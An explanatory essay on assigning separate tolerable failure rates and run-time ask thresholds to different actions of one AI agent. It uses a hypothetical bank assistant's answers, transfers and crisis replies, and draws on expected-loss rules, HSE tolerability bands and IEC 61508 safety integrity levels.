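# Setting different safety thresholds for different actions within one AI agent

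## One agent, many kinds of action

An AI agent can use one model to answer questions, move money and reply to a person in crisis. A failure does far more harm in some of these jobs than in others. A wrong opening time means a wasted trip to a closed branch, but a payment to the wrong account may never be recovered, and a bad reply to a suicidal customer may contribute to a death. Anyone who releases such an agent has to decide how often it may fail, and whether one limit is enough for all its actions or each kind of action needs its own.

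A hypothetical bank has an AI assistant in its app. In one year, the assistant gives 10,000,000 ordinary answers (what a fee is for, when a card will arrive), makes 500,000 transfers and has 10,000 conversations with people in crisis. These figures are invented for illustration. Each answer, transfer and crisis conversation counts as one use, for a total of 10,510,000 uses.

Real products already come close to this. BNN Bloomberg's *Wealthsimple launches AI banking assistant that can help move money, place trades* (2026) describes Penny, an assistant that the Canadian financial company Wealthsimple announced in November 2026. Penny answers questions about a customer's finances, prepares transfers and invoice payments, and helps with share trades, but only the customer can submit a transaction.

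Crisis conversations can come up in a banking app, because debt and suicidal thoughts often go together. *Banks’ role in suicide prevention* (Bond, 2026) cites 2017 research in which one in three debt collection staff at banks and building societies had spoken in the previous year to a customer who said they might take their own life. Those staff deal with people in arrears, so such customers are surely much rarer among everyone who opens a banking app, but there are some. Banks are aware of this, and five of them, including Barclays and Lloyds, have joined a programme on customers at risk of suicide (Bond, *Launching our new Suicide Prevention Action Lab for financial services*, 2026).

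### Agents and action paths

An agent is an AI model connected to tools, so its outputs can change things outside the conversation. The tools are ordinary software, such as a payment system or a customer database, which the model operates by writing commands. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) distinguishes the typically informational failures of chatbots from the operational failures of agents. When a chatbot misstates a fee and the customer notices, nothing outside the chat has changed, but the effect of an agent's payment or deletion remains after the conversation ends, whatever the model writes next.

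That distinction works well for transfers but badly for replies to people in crisis, which may be among the most consequential things the assistant produces even though they are only text and need not involve any tool. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe agents, allows for this by separating failures of behaviour, such as misuse of a tool, from failures in which the text itself is dangerous.

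An action path is the series of steps, including any checks, by which an agent handles one kind of action, from request to effect. On the bank's transfer path, the model works out the payee, the amount and the account to debit, fills in a payment order and passes it to the payment system, which moves the money. The path for ordinary answers is shorter. The model reads the question, looks something up and writes a reply. On the crisis path, the agent has to notice that something is wrong, change how it replies and offer the customer a way to reach a person.

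The paths share one model, and a single conversation can move between them. Suppose a customer asks to move all her savings to her sister and adds that she won't be needing the money. The request is a valid transfer and may also be a sign of crisis. A limit on failed crisis replies helps her only if the agent recognises that it is on the crisis path, and it can get that wrong.

### What counts as a failure

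A failure is an outcome on a path that breaks a stated requirement, whether through the agent's action or inaction. Failures can be counted only if someone has first written the requirement down. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a later version of the same framework, also lists inaction as a failure mode, along with wrong tool parameters and actions taken without confirmation.

For ordinary answers, the usual failure is a wrong or outdated statement. A more serious one is telling a customer something about another customer's account. On the transfer path, the agent can send money to the wrong payee, in the wrong amount, twice, or without the customer's authority. It can also fail to make a transfer the customer properly requested, or report a payment as sent when it never went through.

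On the crisis path, the agent can miss signs that a customer is in danger. Some customers say outright that they are suicidal, but others, as Bond notes, say only something like "this is just too hard", which bank staff can miss too. The agent can also alarm someone who is not in danger. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, warn that people still labelled high-risk after their acute distress has passed may suffer harm within the mental health system. They also point out that an assistant can recognise a crisis and still fail the person by cutting off the conversation or only showing a hotline number.

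False alarms can far outnumber missed emergencies. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave chatbots written psychiatric cases and asked how soon each person needed care. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were. Across all the cases, 763 of the 786 wrong ratings were too urgent. A single failure rate for the crisis path would therefore consist almost entirely of false alarms, so the bank needs a separate requirement and a separate count for each kind of error. The test was also easier than a banking app would be, because every message was long and contained all the relevant facts.

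Severity is how much harm one failure does, including whether anyone can undo it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* treats summarising and scheduling as low-stakes, and financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to insure agents, gives default scores for irreversibility: 0.00 for reading data, 0.80 for sending an email, 0.90 for a committed financial transaction and 1.00 for a permanent deletion. These are starting values, not measured losses, and a company should override them where it has backups or approval steps. They also help little with crises, because the scale has no row for a reply inside the chat.

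*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for judging the risk in agents' actions, treats reversibility more broadly, covering both whether the data can technically be restored and whether the consequences can be undone in practice. For example, a bank may recover a misdirected rent payment after a week, but the customer may have already lost the flat.

### Why an average misleads

Suppose the bank publishes one success rate for its assistant. If every transfer and every crisis conversation in the year failed, 10,000,000 of the 10,510,000 uses would still succeed, a rate of about 95%. If only the 10,000 crisis conversations failed, the rate would be 99.9%. A rate of 99% would be possible even if every crisis conversation and 95,100 transfers, nearly one in five, failed.

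Relying on the average also directs effort to the wrong place. Cutting the failure rate of ordinary answers from 2% to 1% would remove 100,000 failures, ten times the number of crisis conversations in the year. A team told to raise the overall figure would sensibly work on answers about fees and opening hours. According to an article on EngX, a website of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, whether a 3% failure rate is acceptable depends on what happens when the system is wrong.

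Scoring can hide severity even when volume is not a factor. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that the programs used to grade web agents in tests give the same score, zero, to an agent that declines to continue and to one that leaks a user's credit card.

### Release limits, run-time limits and capability thresholds

The word "threshold" covers several different limits, and arguments about agents often slide from one to another.

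The tolerable failure rate is the highest share of a path's uses that may fail if the path is to be released or kept running. People set it in advance for the whole path and check it against many cases. Engineers similarly grade a plant's safety functions by safety integrity level. Costs can inform the figure, but somebody still has to decide whose losses count and how much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of discussions at the AI Action Summit, describes thresholds as answers to the question "how safe is safe enough?" and therefore as full of value judgements, which a precise-looking probability can conceal. The discussions concerned the most advanced AI models, but the point also applies to a bank's transfers.

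The run-time threshold is the estimated chance of failure above which the agent must stop, ask or hand over in a single case. It comes into play thousands of times a day, while the agent is working. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running agents, gives a schematic formula for the risk of one candidate action:

risk = probability of harm × impact of the harm × exposure

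Exposure means how many assets or people the action affects. A control policy then selects a response based on that risk, the system's confidence, how reversible the action is and the agent's authority to take it. Responses include going ahead, going ahead with a warning, trying again and falling back on another provider. For the same chance of error, a small payment has a far lower risk score than a transfer of someone's life savings, and the agent can make the small payment without asking first.

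The formula is only as reliable as the probability put into it. The chatbots tested by Weilnhammer and colleagues nearly always rated their own confidence as "high", including for all 23 emergencies they missed. A run-time threshold that relied on stated confidence would have caught none of those. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian avoid this problem by basing the pause on the requirements of the operation. The agent stops if a required detail is missing (such as which of two payees called Sarah the customer means), if it cannot confirm something it depends on (such as whether the first attempt at a payment went through), or if the customer has not approved this particular commitment. This suits transfers because a payment order has fixed fields, which a crisis conversation lacks.

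The release limit and the run-time limit affect each other, but they are different numbers. An agent that asks more readily will usually let fewer bad transfers through, which helps the path stay within its tolerable failure rate but causes more interruptions. A path can also meet a strict release limit even if the agent occasionally proceeds with a doubtful case, as long as most of the path's cases carry almost no risk.

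Capability thresholds apply to whole models rather than individual actions, so they are not the subject here. They appear in AI companies' safety frameworks, which TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* describes as "if-then" commitments: if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help with making a biological weapon, the company will apply certain safeguards. A model below every capability threshold its maker has set can still do harm, for example by sending a customer's rent to the wrong account.

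### Gates

A gate is a check outside the acting model that can stop an action. It may be a person (like the Wealthsimple customer who has to press send), a fixed rule (such as a ceiling on payments to new payees), or a second model that reviews the first one's orders. The tolerable failure rate applies to the whole path, including its gates, so if the agent fills in the wrong payee and the customer spots it, no money goes to the wrong person. But people make poor gates when they have to approve everything. EngX warns that approvals then become routine, which is itself a risk.

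Replies to users in crisis are harder to hold for review, because the delay leaves the person waiting, which may be the harm the review was meant to prevent. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that passed self-harm cases directly to human support rather than referring users to outside services. Banks are better placed because many have specialist teams for vulnerable customers, though Bond warns that understaffed teams may leave callers on hold for a long time.

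A bank can also block one kind of action entirely. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab said within one week that outside AI agents cannot move customers' money, though authorised connectors may still read balances, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The motives are partly commercial. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that nobody has settled who pays when an agent's payment goes wrong, and that the banks also fear agents will move idle deposits to accounts with better interest. One economist estimates that paying 3% on such deposits would cost three large banks $47 billion a year.

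### Four positions

Views on how to set limits for an agent fall into four broad positions.

- **One strict limit for everything.** The whole agent should meet the limit that its most dangerous path requires, because one model does all the work and any conversation can turn serious.
- **Limits by type of action.** Each path should have its own limit according to its severity, much as Partnership on AI ties the need for monitoring to the stakes and reversibility of what an agent does.
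- **Limits by context instead of type.** The limit should follow the circumstances of the case, since rent for a long-standing landlord and life savings for a payee added ten minutes ago are both transfers.
- **A ban on some actions whatever the measured rate.** Some actions should stay closed to agents however well they test, as transfers now are for outside agents at the four American firms, and as mental health care partly is in states such as Illinois and New Mexico, which, Nichols reports, have restricted the use of AI there.

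## Deriving a tolerable failure rate from the cost of failure

The simplest way to derive a tolerable failure rate is to estimate the cost of one failure, decide how much expected loss is acceptable, and divide that loss by the cost. Expected loss is the chance of a failure multiplied by its cost. Suppose that at the bank a bad answer costs €2 on average, a wrong transfer €1,000 and a failed crisis response €100,000. These figures, like the yearly volumes, are invented. They include harm to the customer as well as the bank's own costs. A failed crisis response here means a missed or mishandled emergency, not a false alarm.

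### Two rules and the limits they give

Rule A allows the same expected loss, €0.02, on every use of the assistant. If a wrong answer costs €2, answers may be wrong 1% of the time, because 1% of €2 is €0.02. A transfer may fail once in 50,000 uses and a crisis response once in 5,000,000.

Under Rule B, the bank accepts a risk budget of €300,000 for the whole year and gives each path a third of it. A share of €100,000 covers 50,000 bad answers, 100 wrong transfers or one failed crisis response.

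| Path | Uses a year | Loss per failure | Limit under Rule A | Failures a year under A | Limit under Rule B | Failures a year under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10,000,000 | €2 | 1% | 100,000 | 0.5% | 50,000 |
| Transfers | 500,000 | €1,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 10 | 1 in 5,000 | 100 |
| Crisis responses | 10,000 | €100,000 | 1 in 5,000,000 | 0.002 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

If L is the loss per failure and N is the number of uses a year, the limit is 0.02 / L under Rule A and 100,000 / (N × L) under Rule B. Only Rule B depends on volume. If crisis conversations doubled to 20,000 a year, their limit under Rule B would tighten to 1 in 20,000, keeping the bank's expected number of failures at one a year. Their limit under Rule A would stay the same, so the expected number of failures would double.

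Rule A therefore gives each customer the same protection however many others use the path, while Rule B controls the yearly total. Rule B sets a looser limit on paths with few users, which is why the two crisis limits differ by a factor of 500. Rule A's crisis limit is also close to meaningless in practice, because at this volume it allows one failure in 500 years, and the bank could never run enough tests to show that it had met the limit.

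One weakness of Rule B is that the limits depend on how the bank counts its paths. If it split transfers into payments to known payees and payments to new ones, there would be four shares of €75,000. Transfers as a whole would then have €150,000, and the crisis path would lose a quarter of its allowance without any change in the danger. American rules for rocket launches once had a similar structure, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Explosive debris, toxic release and blast each had a limit of 30 in a million. The regulator later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total but lets a launch offset more debris with less toxic gas.

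### When an equal split is cheapest

Equal thirds look arbitrary, but under one assumption about the cost of improvement they are the cheapest way to stay within the budget. Suppose every tenfold cut in failures costs k euros a year, on any path and from any starting point. Going from 1% to 0.1% costs k, and going from 0.1% to 0.01% costs k again. If a path's expected yearly loss is x₀ before any spending and x afterwards, the bill for that path is

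k × log₁₀(x₀ / x)

The bank wants the smallest total bill for which the three values of x add up to €300,000. Lagrange's method deals with such a constraint by adding a term, λ × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 300,000), to the total bill. The multiplier λ is the amount the bank would save if it could allow one more euro of loss. Setting the derivative for each path to zero gives

−k / (x ln 10) + λ = 0, so x = k / (λ ln 10)

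k and λ are the same for every path, so x is too. If one path had a smaller expected loss than another, the bank would be paying more on that path to remove the last euro of loss, so it could save money by relaxing that path a little and tightening the other.

The same step can set the size of the budget. If the bank minimises the sum of what it spends on improvements and its expected loss, λ equals 1 and each path should carry a loss of k / ln 10, or about 0.43k. Rule B's €100,000 per path is then right if a tenfold cut costs about €230,000 a year. Cutting a path's loss from €1,000,000 to €100,000 would save €900,000 for that price, but the next tenfold cut would save only €90,000.

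When costs differ, each path's share of the budget should be proportional to its own k. If a tenfold cut in the failure rate costs four times as much on the crisis path as on either of the others, the crisis path gets €200,000 of the budget and the others get €50,000 each. The crisis limit then loosens to 1 in 5,000, and the transfer limit tightens to 1 in 10,000. This split is the cheapest way to keep the total at €300,000, but it gives people in crisis less protection because protecting them is expensive.

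The cost of safety may also depend on volume. Better training and testing cost roughly the same whether a path has ten thousand uses or ten million, but checking every use costs more as uses increase. If k is proportional to volume, the cheapest shares are also proportional to volume, and every use carries the same expected loss, which is Rule A. The choice between the rules therefore depends partly on whether the bank pays for safety once per path or once per use.

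### When the agent should stop and ask

A release limit covers a whole path and leaves open what the agent should do about one doubtful transfer. The classic rule for this comes from pattern recognition, where Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best policy for a system that may decline to classify a case. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state it in terms of cost: the system should abstain when the expected loss of its best guess is greater than the cost of abstaining. For the bank's agent, abstaining usually means asking the customer, so it should

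ask if q × L > c

where q is the chance that this particular action fails, L is the loss if it does and c is the cost of asking. If a question costs €1 in time and irritation, a transfer needs a check when its chance of failure is above 0.1%. An ordinary answer needs one only above 50%.

The agent does not need an exact estimate of q. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which abstaining costs a fifth as much as an error. The system then only needs to establish that its confidence is above 80%, and it makes no difference whether that confidence is 88% or 96%. This helps less with transfers, where the agent has to distinguish a 0.05% risk from a 0.2% risk.

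*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a rule for decisions where one kind of error can cost much more than another. The system picks the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting on the less likely possibility. In the paper's example, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the full amount, and one that approves a legitimate payment earns 2% of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in customer annoyance, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. The threshold depends on the amount as well as the type of action, which supports the case for setting limits by context. European payment law already ties some permitted fraud rates to the size of the payment.

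On the crisis path, the agent can miss an emergency or raise a false alarm. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) gives a threshold for each error, equal to the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of that error. Suppose that the agent abstains by asking a customer whether they are safe, which costs €1, and that a missed emergency costs €100,000 and a false alarm €50. The agent should then ask whenever the chance of a crisis is between 1 in 100,000 and 98%. But about one in every thousand uses of the assistant is a crisis conversation, so under this rule the agent might ask a large share of the people who only want to know about a card fee. The cost of asking should not be fixed at €1, because a question about suicide costs more when nothing prompted it, and customers who get it every week will stop taking it seriously. Chow's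 rule allows the cost of abstaining to vary from case to case, as it does in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023).

Bad probability estimates are a more serious problem. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimates contain errors, a separate threshold for each class of case gives a better trade-off between errors and abstentions than Chow's single threshold. This is a reason to use separate run-time thresholds even where severity is the same. Elkan notes that some classifiers give probabilities that are far too extreme but still rank cases correctly, and he recommends finding the threshold by experiment. That still requires estimates that rank cases correctly, and the confidence ratings from the chatbots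 that answered "high" on every emergency they missed did not.

A bank that does not want to put a monetary value on each question the agent asks can instead set a target for the average loss and let the agent act on as many cases as the target allows. Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy is still a cut-off on the expected loss of each case. But a sensible cut-off does not guarantee a tolerable average. If every transfer had a chance of failure just under 0.1%, the agent would never ask, and the bank would have 500 wrong transfers a year, though Rule B allows only 100.

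### How regulators set tolerable risk

Safety regulators have set such figures for decades, mostly for risks of death. The best-known British figures come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator for safety at work, whose *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three bands. A yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them, is unacceptable whatever the benefits. A chance below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable if whoever creates it has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

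The upper figure was based more on observation than calculation. Risktec, a safety consultancy, explains that 1 in 1,000 was roughly the risk that high-risk groups faced in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing, and that it looks lenient for oil and gas plants. HSE says that "these limits rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the yearly death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438.

The duty to reduce risk further therefore matters more than the ceiling. It comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and organisations mostly meet it by following established good practice, according to the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*. They must also adopt any further safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a safeguard would cost the bank €60,000 a year and cut failed crisis responses from one a year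 to one every two years, a benefit worth €50,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but under the gross disproportion test the bank would probably have to adopt it, even though the bank already meets its limit.

That test is now disputed in Britain. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health and safety risk* recounts that a court called it an "unjustified gloss" on the law in 2011, and that a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended in November 2025 replacing it with a test of what is proportionate. The UK government responded in March 2026 with a plan to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. It also said the nuclear industry had become too cautious, with a target for public radiation exposure of 0.02 millisieverts a year when the average person in the UK receives 2.6 from all sources. Its remedy is a panel to clarify how the industry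 should apply the three bands, which will remain in place.

HSE's figures give a sense of scale, although they do not apply to a bank's chat assistant. Assume that one failed crisis response in ten contributes to a death. Under Rule B, a person who has one crisis conversation a year then faces a risk of 1 in 100,000, which would be in HSE's tolerable band. Under Rule A the risk would be 1 in 50 million, far below the level that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. But HSE counts risk per person per year, usually for a hypothetical person with high exposure. A limit per use can look safe even when the people who need the path most face a much larger risk. For example, a customer with ten crisis conversations in a year would face a risk of 1 in 10,000 under Rule B, which is HSE's upper limit for the public.

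Some regulators set separate limits for accidents with many victims. HSE considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Dutch nuclear rules go further, Koessler and colleagues report, and require an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times less likely. Rules A and B have no comparable limit. Both treat 100 unrelated wrong transfers the same as one faulty update that misdirects 100 payments in an afternoon. An agent that runs on one model is prone to the second kind of failure, and a bank that follows the Dutch approach would need a separate, stricter limit for it.

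Other industries adopted HSE's approach from nuclear power, but not always with the same numerical limits. In a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, hosted by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), HSE explains that limits need not be the same in every industry because hazards differ and people accept some more readily than others.

### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI ask whether AI companies should adopt limits of this kind. They focus on catastrophes such as attacks with biological weapons, but much of their reasoning also applies to transfers. A risk threshold directly specifies how likely a given harm may be, whereas a capability threshold relies on a proxy for harm. It also lets a company compare different dangers in one unit and spend its safety budget consistently. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for a company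 to decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A regulator can also set the threshold and let companies find the cheapest safeguards that meet it.

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds are hard to use, mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare, and general-purpose models have more uses than anyone can foresee. A strict threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and choosing the level means deciding how much to value a life or how cautious to be under uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Crossing one might oblige a company to notify its board or run further tests, without automatically stopping a release. They would prefer regulators to set the thresholds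 rather than companies, because companies do not bear most of the harm.

This caution applies more to some of the bank's paths than to others. Wrong transfers are common enough to count, customers complain about them and the loss is in euros, so the bank could reasonably use a limit to decide whether to keep that path open. Failed crisis responses are rare and the bank may never learn of them, so a limit on them can do little more than prompt questions. Participants at the AI Action Summit likewise warned against using one standard for every domain when the evidence differs so much between them. Some also pointed out that nuclear power was new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

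Precise figures from other industries are less authoritative than they look. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from one another, and that few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Many settled on 1 in 1 million a year for the death of an individual, but the accepted figures for an accident with 1,000 deaths range from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion.

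### Objections to pricing harm

HSE puts a price on preventing a death when it compares safety measures, although many people object to doing so. In 2001 it used a figure of about £1,000,000 per death prevented, which came from road planning. This is what society will pay to remove small risks from many people, and HSE insists that it is neither the worth of a real person nor compensation for losing one. If one failed crisis response in ten contributes to a death, and the bank counts no other harm, its €100,000 per failure comes to €1,000,000 per death. That is probably too low today, because prices have risen a great deal since 2001 and HSE thinks higher values are appropriate for risks to which people are especially averse.

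An organisation that doesn't put a price on failure still sets one through its decisions. If the bank turns down a €230,000 measure that would prevent 0.9 failed crisis responses a year, it has valued each failure at less than about €256,000. Koessler and colleagues make the same argument about AI companies, which already make such trade-offs implicitly each time they release a model.

Consent is a harder problem. A person in crisis has not agreed to bear a risk so that other customers can get quick answers about fees, and accepting an app's terms of use hardly counts as agreement. Expected-loss rules ignore who suffers the loss, so the cheapest split could loosen the crisis limit to 1 in 5,000. HSE's equity principle gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection regardless of cost, while its utility principle requires a safeguard to be worth its cost. HSE applies equity at the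 top of its scale and mostly utility below.

The bank could do the same by first fixing a maximum risk for people in crisis and then dividing the budget. With a maximum of 1 in 10,000, the crisis path could use only €100,000, even if improvements there cost four times as much, and the other two paths would share the remaining €200,000. The bank would be back to equal thirds, this time for a moral reason. However, HSE warns that such limits can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases and spend far too much on them.

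Nobody can estimate the cost of a failed crisis response to within a factor of ten, and the limit is inversely proportional to that cost. At €1,000,000 per failure, Rule A's crisis limit would fall to 1 in 50,000,000 and Rule B's to 1 in 100,000. The agent would have to ask its €1 question once the risk reached one in a million. The limits for answers and transfers would not change. Under the earlier assumption about costs, meeting the tighter crisis limit would require one more tenfold cut in the failure rate, which would cost about €230,000 a year.

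Uncertainty about severity is a reason to set a stricter limit, not to omit one. If the true loss is equally likely to be €10,000 or €1,000,000, the average is €505,000, and Rule B's limit becomes about 1 in 50,000. HSE also asks for stricter measures as uncertainty grows, particularly where the harm is irreversible. The crisis limit is stricter than the transfer limit under Rule A if a failed crisis response costs more than €1,000, and under Rule B if it costs more than €50,000. This order is less robust under Rule B, where overestimating the cost by a factor of two would erase the difference.

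Strict limits can also do harm by making the agent refuse or delay. An agent that declined every transfer would never pay the wrong person, so Franc and colleagues pair the error rate on accepted cases with coverage, the share of cases the system accepts. The bank would need both figures unless it counts wrongful refusals as failures. Asking a €1 question about each of the 500,000 transfers would also cost €500,000 a year, five times the transfer path's share of the budget. If one delayed payment in a thousand led to a loss of €5,000, for example through a missed deadline on a flat, each question would cost €6 on average, and the agent should ask only when the chance of error is above 0.6%.

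When a safeguard moves danger elsewhere, HSE says the operator has to subtract the added risk from the benefit. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives the example of a plant that stores a chemical in drums instead of one large tank, which makes the neighbours safer but the workers who change the drums less safe. A handover from the agent to the bank's staff also adds a risk that has to be subtracted. If one in a hundred customers in crisis comes to serious harm while waiting on hold, at the assumed €100,000 each, a handover costs €1,000 on average. The agent should then keep talking to the customer unless its own chance of failing is above 1%.

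## How safety integrity levels work in engineered systems

Engineers set different safety limits for different functions of one product long before AI agents existed. A car's brakes, for example, must meet a stricter limit than its headlights. Much of this practice follows IEC 61508, a standard for electrical and electronic safety systems that the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in the late 1990s. It applies to equipment such as emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants, and other committees have adapted it for industries such as railways and machinery.

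A bank's assistant does not have to meet IEC 61508. The standard's definition of harm covers injury and damage to health, so it would include some failed crisis responses but not a lost payment. The standard's method is still useful to the bank because it turns a judgement about tolerable risk into a requirement for one function.

### From a hazard to a safety function

*An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) describes a life cycle of 16 stages, from a system's concept to its disposal. The safety work starts at the third stage, when engineers list the ways the equipment could go dangerously wrong. For a car, they would include a wheel coming off at high speed, but not an engine cutting out on starting, which is only a nuisance.

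For each hazardous event, engineers estimate the risk without protection and compare it with the tolerable risk. The difference is the risk reduction they need. They should first consider removing the hazard, for instance by building a bridge over a railway instead of a level crossing. If the hazard remains, they can add a safety function, which brings the equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. The size of the required reduction determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 for the smallest to SIL 4 for the largest.

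One such function is the dead man's handle on a train, a lever the driver has to hold down. If the driver collapses and lets go, the emergency brakes come on after a second or two. Railway authorities know how often drivers collapse and set their own targets for tolerable risk, so they can work out how reliable the handle has to be. Ladkin suggests it should be SIL 2 or SIL 3. In January 2003, the device did not act when a driver had a heart attack near Waterfall in New South Wales, and the train derailed, killing seven people.

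The standard defines tolerable risk as risk that is acceptable given the current values of society, which is little help in deciding how much risk to tolerate. Ladkin points out that more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads and people kept driving, so by this definition the roads were safe. IEC 61508 also doesn't prescribe a SIL for any particular application, as Omron's *How do the requirements of IEC 61508 change* explains. A bank that adopted the method would still have to choose between Rule A and Rule B.

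### The two tables

IEC 61508 has one table for functions that act only on demand and another for functions in frequent or continuous use. Intertek (2026) reproduces both from the 2010 edition. The risk reduction in the last column is 1 divided by the chance of failure per demand.

| Level | On demand: chance of dangerous failure per demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction on demand |
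|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 times |

Each range of failure rates includes its lower bound and excludes its upper bound. A higher SIL means a lower chance of failure. Sovrano and Masetti (2022) incorrectly write in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* that a higher level means a greater risk of failure.

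According to HSE, the first table applies to functions that face no more than one demand a year. An emergency shutdown may go unused for years, so what matters is whether it works when needed. A car's steering is always in use, so a failure can do harm at once and engineers count failures per hour. The two tables agree at one demand a year. Engineers often round a year to 10,000 hours, so a continuous function with 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour fails about once in ten years. A function that faces one demand a year and fails one time in ten also lets a hazard through about once in ten years.

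### One assignment in full

Suppose that a chemical tank would burst once in 10 years without protection, and that the operator can tolerate a burst once in 10,000 years. The safety function is an automatic valve that cuts off the supply when the pressure gets too high. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level* reproduces the IEC's formula for this case:

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

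The demand rate is 0.1 a year and the tolerable hazard rate is 0.0001 a year. The valve can therefore fail on at most 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001 of demands, or one in 1,000, which means it has to reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000.

A failure probability of exactly 10⁻³ is at the strictest end of SIL 2. SIL 2 also includes valves that fail nearly once in 100 demands, and with one of those the tank would burst about every 1,000 years, ten times too often. The engineers must therefore either specify the 1 in 1,000 figure along with SIL 2, or choose SIL 3, where any qualifying valve is good enough. A small change in the estimates can also change the required level. If the tank would burst every 8 years without the valve instead of every 10, the valve may fail on at most 0.0008 of demands, which is SIL 3.

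The difference between 0.001 and 0.0008 is slight for the valve itself, but the boundary between levels matters more for any software that controls the valve, because a different level can require different development methods.

Several functions can share the reduction. A relief valve that fails once in 10 demands and a shutdown system that fails once in 100 together also reduce the risk a thousandfold, if their failures are independent. The formula also assumes independence. If the fault that raises the pressure also disables the shut-off valve, the tank will burst more often than the formula predicts.

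### The same calculation for the bank

A gate on the bank's transfer path does the same job as the shut-off valve. Suppose the model alone would get 1,000 of the year's 500,000 transfers wrong. Rule B allows 100, so the gate may miss one bad transfer in ten. On the crisis path, suppose the model alone would fail in 100 of the 10,000 conversations. Rule B allows one failure, so a gate there may miss only one bad reply in 100.

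Both gates face far more than one demand a year, so the per-hour table applies. One failed crisis response a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ failures an hour, and 100 wrong transfers a year are about 1.1 × 10⁻² an hour. Even SIL 1 requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ failures an hour, or less than one in 11 years, so neither limit corresponds to any SIL. Looking up these miss rates in the on-demand table would wrongly place the crisis gate just inside SIL 1 and the transfer gate just short of it.

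A company could get a very different SIL by using the wrong table. Rule B's limit of 1 in 10,000 crisis conversations looks like SIL 3 in the on-demand table. Rule A's limit of 1 in 5,000,000 looks stricter than SIL 4 in that table, but at this volume it is only SIL 2 in the per-hour table. A claim that an agent "meets SIL 3" therefore means little unless the company says what it counted and how often people use the path.

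Failure limits per use suit an agent better than failure limits per hour. A broken valve stays broken until someone repairs it, so how long it is broken matters, but a model can get one conversation wrong and the next one right.

The lack of a level below SIL 1 is also a problem in engineering. Ladkin credits the software engineer Martyn Thomas with pointing out that a function allowed one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours can be vital and hard to build, yet has no SIL and so no guidance on methods. Rule B's crisis limit is almost exactly at this rate. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* excludes a system that can meet the tolerable risk on its own with less than SIL 1, so the gap will remain in the next edition if the IEC keeps that scope.

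### Adding up the hazards

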